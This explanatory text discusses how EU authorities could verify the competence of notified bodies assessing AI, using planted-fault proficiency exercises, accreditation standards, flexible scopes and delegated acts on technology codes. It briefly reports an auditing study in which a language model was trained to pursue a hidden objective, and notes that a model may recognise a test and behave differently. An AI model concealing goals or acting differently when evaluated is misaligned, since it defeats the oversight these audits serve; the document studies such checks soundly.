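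The Medical Device Regulation requires authorities to review a sample of notified bodies' assessments of technical documentation and to observe those bodies' staff auditing manufacturers. The AI Act requires authorities to monitor notified bodies but has no comparable rule on observed audits.

A proficiency test compares several laboratories' results on the same item. Suppose an organiser sends each laboratory a water sample with 10 micrograms of lead per litre and treats 0.5 micrograms as a normal deviation. A laboratory that reports 11.6 scores (11.6 − 10) / 0.5 = 3.2. Organisers usually treat a score between 2 and 3, in either direction, as a warning and a score beyond 3 as a failure.

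AI is in some ways easier to use for such a test than water, because every laboratory can get an identical copy as long as the organiser freezes the version until the test ends. The correct answer is harder to establish. Organisers sometimes use the laboratories' average result when they don't know the true value, but that average would be wrong if every evaluator missed the same fault. Organisers can avoid this problem by planting the faults themselves.

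### An exercise with planted faults

Suppose an authority takes a copy of the triage software and lists 100 things it should do, such as keeping a patient's place in the queue when the wording of a letter changes. Engineers alter the copy so that it fails at 20 of them, five in each of four areas, and confirm that it still does the other 80. Three evaluators hold the same codes for medical devices, generative AI and agents. Each gets the list and has two weeks to report which items fail.

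| | Evaluator A | Evaluator B | Evaluator C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording faults found (of 5) | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Booking faults found (of 5) | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Scan faults found (of 5) | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Medical urgency faults found (of 5) | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Detection rate | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| Working items reported as faulty (of 80) | 4 | 32 | 2 |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 40% | 2.5% |

A and B have the same detection rate, but only a third of B's 48 reports are correct. If it relied on B, the triage company would spend most of its time looking for faults that don't exist. An evaluator who reported all 100 items would detect every fault, so the detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate.

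A client who checked only the reported faults would think A and C equally good, because 80% of each one's reports are correct. The client wouldn't see that C had missed 12 faults. In ordinary work nobody knows how many faults exist, which is the main reason for planting them.

The results for each area are the most useful for setting scope. A seems to know language models and agents but not emergency medicine, while C has the opposite strengths. Together they would have found all 20 faults, with at most six false alarms. The authority could let A keep its codes provided it works with a medical specialist.

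Twenty faults are too few to support fine distinctions. An evaluator who finds 16 of 20 could have a true detection rate from about 58% to 92%. A found one of the five urgency faults, which gives a range of about 4% to 62%. A poor result in one area therefore justifies an interview or a second exercise, but not withdrawing a code.

The list of 100 items also tells the evaluators what to test, so the toy specialist who never thinks of trying a long message would do better in the exercise than in real life. Part of the exercise should therefore come without a list. Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones, and they are useless once evaluators hear about them. An evaluator that knows it is being tested may also assign its best people. An authority could avoid that by having a cooperative company submit the faulty software as an ordinary client.

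Anthropic ran a small exercise of this kind in 2025. Its researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four other teams, who didn't know the objective, to investigate the model. Three teams found it. The fourth, which could query the model but not access its internals or training data, did not. The exercise couldn't produce a detection rate because it had only one planted objective. The difference in access may explain the fourth team's failure better than any difference in skill, so an authority comparing evaluators would have to give them all the same access.

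### How accreditation standards treat competence

European co-operation for Accreditation (2025), the association of Europe's national accreditation bodies, describes accreditation as an authoritative statement of a body's technical competence. How much a client can learn from this statement depends on the standard the accreditation body used and how it wrote the scope.

ISO/IEC 42006:2025 is for bodies that certify AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, which requires each certifier to define the competence needed for each role, including reviewing applications, auditing clients and deciding on certificates. ISO/IEC 42006 adds that auditors must understand the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001, how organisations develop and use AI systems, and what risks those systems create. A team can combine its members'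 knowledge. But auditors still assess the client's management system, so a certifier could meet the standard without ever having measured a model's error rate.

ISO/IEC 17065 is for bodies that certify products, and ISO/IEC 17025 is for laboratories. The scopes look quite different from one another:

| Standard | What the scope usually specifies | Possible entry for AI |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 with ISO/IEC 42006 | The management-system standard, sometimes with sectors | ISO/IEC 42001 |
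| ISO/IEC 17065 | The type of product, the certification scheme and the requirements | Emotion recognition systems, AI Act, Annex VII |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | The item tested, the property measured and the method | Software that ranks letters; change in rank after rewording; in-house method 12 |

The laboratory's scope is the most informative, because it combines application and technique in one line and identifies the test. A hospital could ask for method 12 and judge whether it covers the right kind of letter. The product certifier's scope covers much more work but gives less detail about how the certifier does it.

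EU product laws don't specify which of these standards a notified body should meet. Accreditation bodies in different countries therefore used different ones, so notified bodies doing the same work faced different requirements. European co-operation for Accreditation's *EA Accreditation for Notification (AfN) Project Report* (2026) tries to end this by choosing a preferred standard for each procedure. It chose ISO/IEC 17065 for assessments under Annex VII of the AI Act, the procedure for biometric systems that go to a notified body. According to an earlier edition quoted by Jacobs and colleagues, this is because the procedure includes an assessment of technical documentation as well as an audit of the quality management system.

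A firm accredited only to certify AI management systems therefore has the wrong accreditation for this work, even though its certificate mentions AI. The preferred standards have been mandatory for accreditation bodies since April 2023, but a country's notifying authority may publish a different choice.

Some critics of the report objected that ISO/IEC 17065 doesn't cover testing. European co-operation for Accreditation replied that clauses 6.2.1 and 6.2.2 require a certifier to meet the relevant requirements of ISO/IEC 17025 when testing is involved. This requirement matters for AI because a notified body must run its own tests if the provider's tests don't satisfy it. Others objected that the standard doesn't mention professional judgement. The project team answered that the general competence requirements cover it. This reply is weaker because it leaves each accreditation body to decide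 how to check a reviewer's judgement.

Some product laws, such as those on radio equipment and recreational boats, let a manufacturer choose a procedure in which the notified body mainly assesses the manufacturer's quality system. The preferred standard for this procedure is often ISO/IEC 17021-1. Jacobs and colleagues point out that accreditation bodies then also require auditors to know the product well enough to make professional judgements about its requirements. Accreditation bodies therefore already accept that skill in auditing procedures isn't enough, and they could add a similar requirement for knowledge of the AI technique.

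Other product procedures have the opposite gap. In a type examination, the notified body examines a product's design and a specimen but doesn't have to audit the manufacturer's quality system. Amended Article 43(3) of the AI Act requires that audit for high-risk AI in regulated products, whichever procedure the product law uses. A body that has only examined lift designs will need people who can audit how a company manages its training data and model updates.

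Medical devices are an exception to most of this, because authorities assess the notified bodies for devices directly and don't rely on accreditation. The notified body for the triage software may therefore have no accreditation certificate to show a client.

### Flexible scopes

A laboratory with a fixed scope needs its accreditation body's approval before it can offer a new method as accredited. That is tolerable when methods last ten years, but a method for testing agents may need changes every few months. Accreditation bodies already address this with flexible scopes, which let a laboratory add or change methods within agreed limits without a new application.

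Suppose a laboratory is accredited to measure how much rewording English referral letters changes the triage software's rankings. Under a flexible scope for tests that alter a model's text inputs, it could add German letters, longer letters or a newer model. It couldn't add a test that reads the model's internal activity or runs an agent on the live internet, because those tests rely on different principles and the accreditation body has never checked whether the laboratory can do them.

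The laboratory must show beforehand that it can manage such changes itself. It needs a written procedure and named people with the authority to approve a method. It must validate each new method before using it for clients, keep the records, and maintain an up-to-date list of what it offers. The accreditation body examines some of the additions at the laboratory's next assessment.

The obvious danger is that the laboratory approves its own work, and it has a commercial reason to decide that a method is ready when a client is waiting. Accreditation bodies may leave up to two years between on-site assessments, so a laboratory that introduced a faulty method just after one visit and used it for four clients a month could issue 96 reports before the next visit.

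For AI, it is also hard to tell when a method has gone outside the agreed limits. A rewording test that worked on last year's model may no longer measure the same thing on a model that recognises the test and behaves differently, even though the written method is unchanged. One remedy would be to require the laboratory to use planted faults to revalidate the method on each new generation of models, and to send the results to the accreditation body within a few weeks.

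The AI Act's technology codes already give notified bodies much of this freedom, but without the conditions. A body that earned AIH 0301 with text chatbots can go on to assess models that read scans. The code list doesn't require it to validate a new test or publish a list of its methods. Authorities could ask for both when they grant the code. An accredited body might already have to do both under its accreditation, which is a good reason to check a body's accreditation as well as its code when choosing one.

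### Changing the EU's list of codes

The Commission changes the list by delegated act under Article 30(2) of the AI Act. A delegated act lets it amend minor parts of a law without a new vote on the whole law. The change must respond to technical progress, advances in knowledge or new scientific evidence.

Before adopting the act, the Commission consults experts, including those from member states. The European Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. If both confirm early that they won't object, the act can take effect sooner. The Parliament and the Council gave the Commission this power for five years from 27 July 2026. The power renews automatically unless one of them opposes the renewal, and either can revoke it at any time.

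In comments the Council of the EU collected, Germany wanted the codes set outside the Act, as they are under most product laws. A list outside the Act could be quicker to change, because the Parliament and the Council wouldn't each have months to object. But a separate list doesn't guarantee updates. The device codes are in a separate regulation, yet language models still fall under a software code the Commission wrote in 2017.

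France accepted the delegated acts but wanted the Commission to take "utmost account" of the opinion of the AI Board, which represents the member states. France argued that unilateral changes could disrupt existing notifications and create legal uncertainty for national authorities. The final text of Article 30(2) doesn't include this duty. Member states can still block a change through the Council, but only by rejecting the whole act, whereas the Board could have suggested a better code.

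France's worry about existing notifications is reasonable. Suppose the Commission splits AIH 0401, the code for emerging technologies, into one code for agents and another for everything else. A body that earned the old code by testing agents should presumably get only the agent code. Article 30(2) has no rule for this, so the delegated act would have to include one. If every holder automatically received both codes, clients could not use them to tell the existing bodies apart.

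A new code also has no practical effect until a body's scope includes it. Extending a body's scope under the AI Act requires a new application and notification. The Commission and the other member states then have two weeks to object if an accreditation certificate supports the body's competence, and two months if the body relies on other documents. The examination before notification could take far longer, as it does for device bodies.

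### How fast agents change

One measure of progress in agents is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. Suppose time horizons double every four months.

At that rate, time horizons would grow by a factor of 1.7 during the ordinary three-month objection period and 2.8 during the extended one. If the Commission first spent six months drafting the change and consulting experts, and the extended period applied, time horizons would be eight times as long when the new code took effect.

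The same code would still cover agents that can complete longer tasks, so the EU wouldn't need a new one every four months. But the evidence that a body deserves the code does go out of date. A reviewer who qualified by following agents through one-hour tasks may never have had to trace a mistake through a task that would take a person three working days. At the assumed rate, agents would progress from the shorter tasks to the longer ones in about a year and a half. The real rate may differ between kinds of task, so agents might improve faster at writing software than at booking hospital tests.

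Delegated acts can update the terms used in the list, but the bodies need repeated checks to keep the evidence of their competence current. For bodies that assess AI agents, once a year would be a sensible minimum. Without changing the list, an authority could publish the date of the latest check beside each code, along with the kind of system the body had tested.

### Guidelines and the first AI designations

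The European Commission's promised guidelines on the competence and designation of AI assessment bodies will partly determine how demanding the first checks are. When the Commission promised them in November 2025, it admitted that designation was running late. In January 2026, the Commission's *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (2026) announced that the AI Office was drafting guidance on the Act and would cover a broad range of practical issues that year.

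The amended Act sets a deadline of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on combining its requirements with those of product laws, but no deadline for guidelines on the competence of notified bodies. Authorities can designate bodies without the competence guidelines, but they would then have to decide for themselves how many systems a reviewer must have tested.

According to *Notified bodies*, an announcement by Italy's accreditation body, Accredia, there is a new edition of *EA-2/17*, the document accreditation bodies must follow when they accredit bodies for notification. It covers several recent EU laws and should make accreditation certificates from different countries easier to compare, but authorities can't use it to decide how much experience with agents is enough.

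If AI designation procedures start only in early 2027, as Team-NB thought possible, the first bodies will receive their codes less than a year before the rules for biometric systems apply in December. Authorities would have little time to run even one exercise with planted faults before those bodies began issuing legally required certificates.
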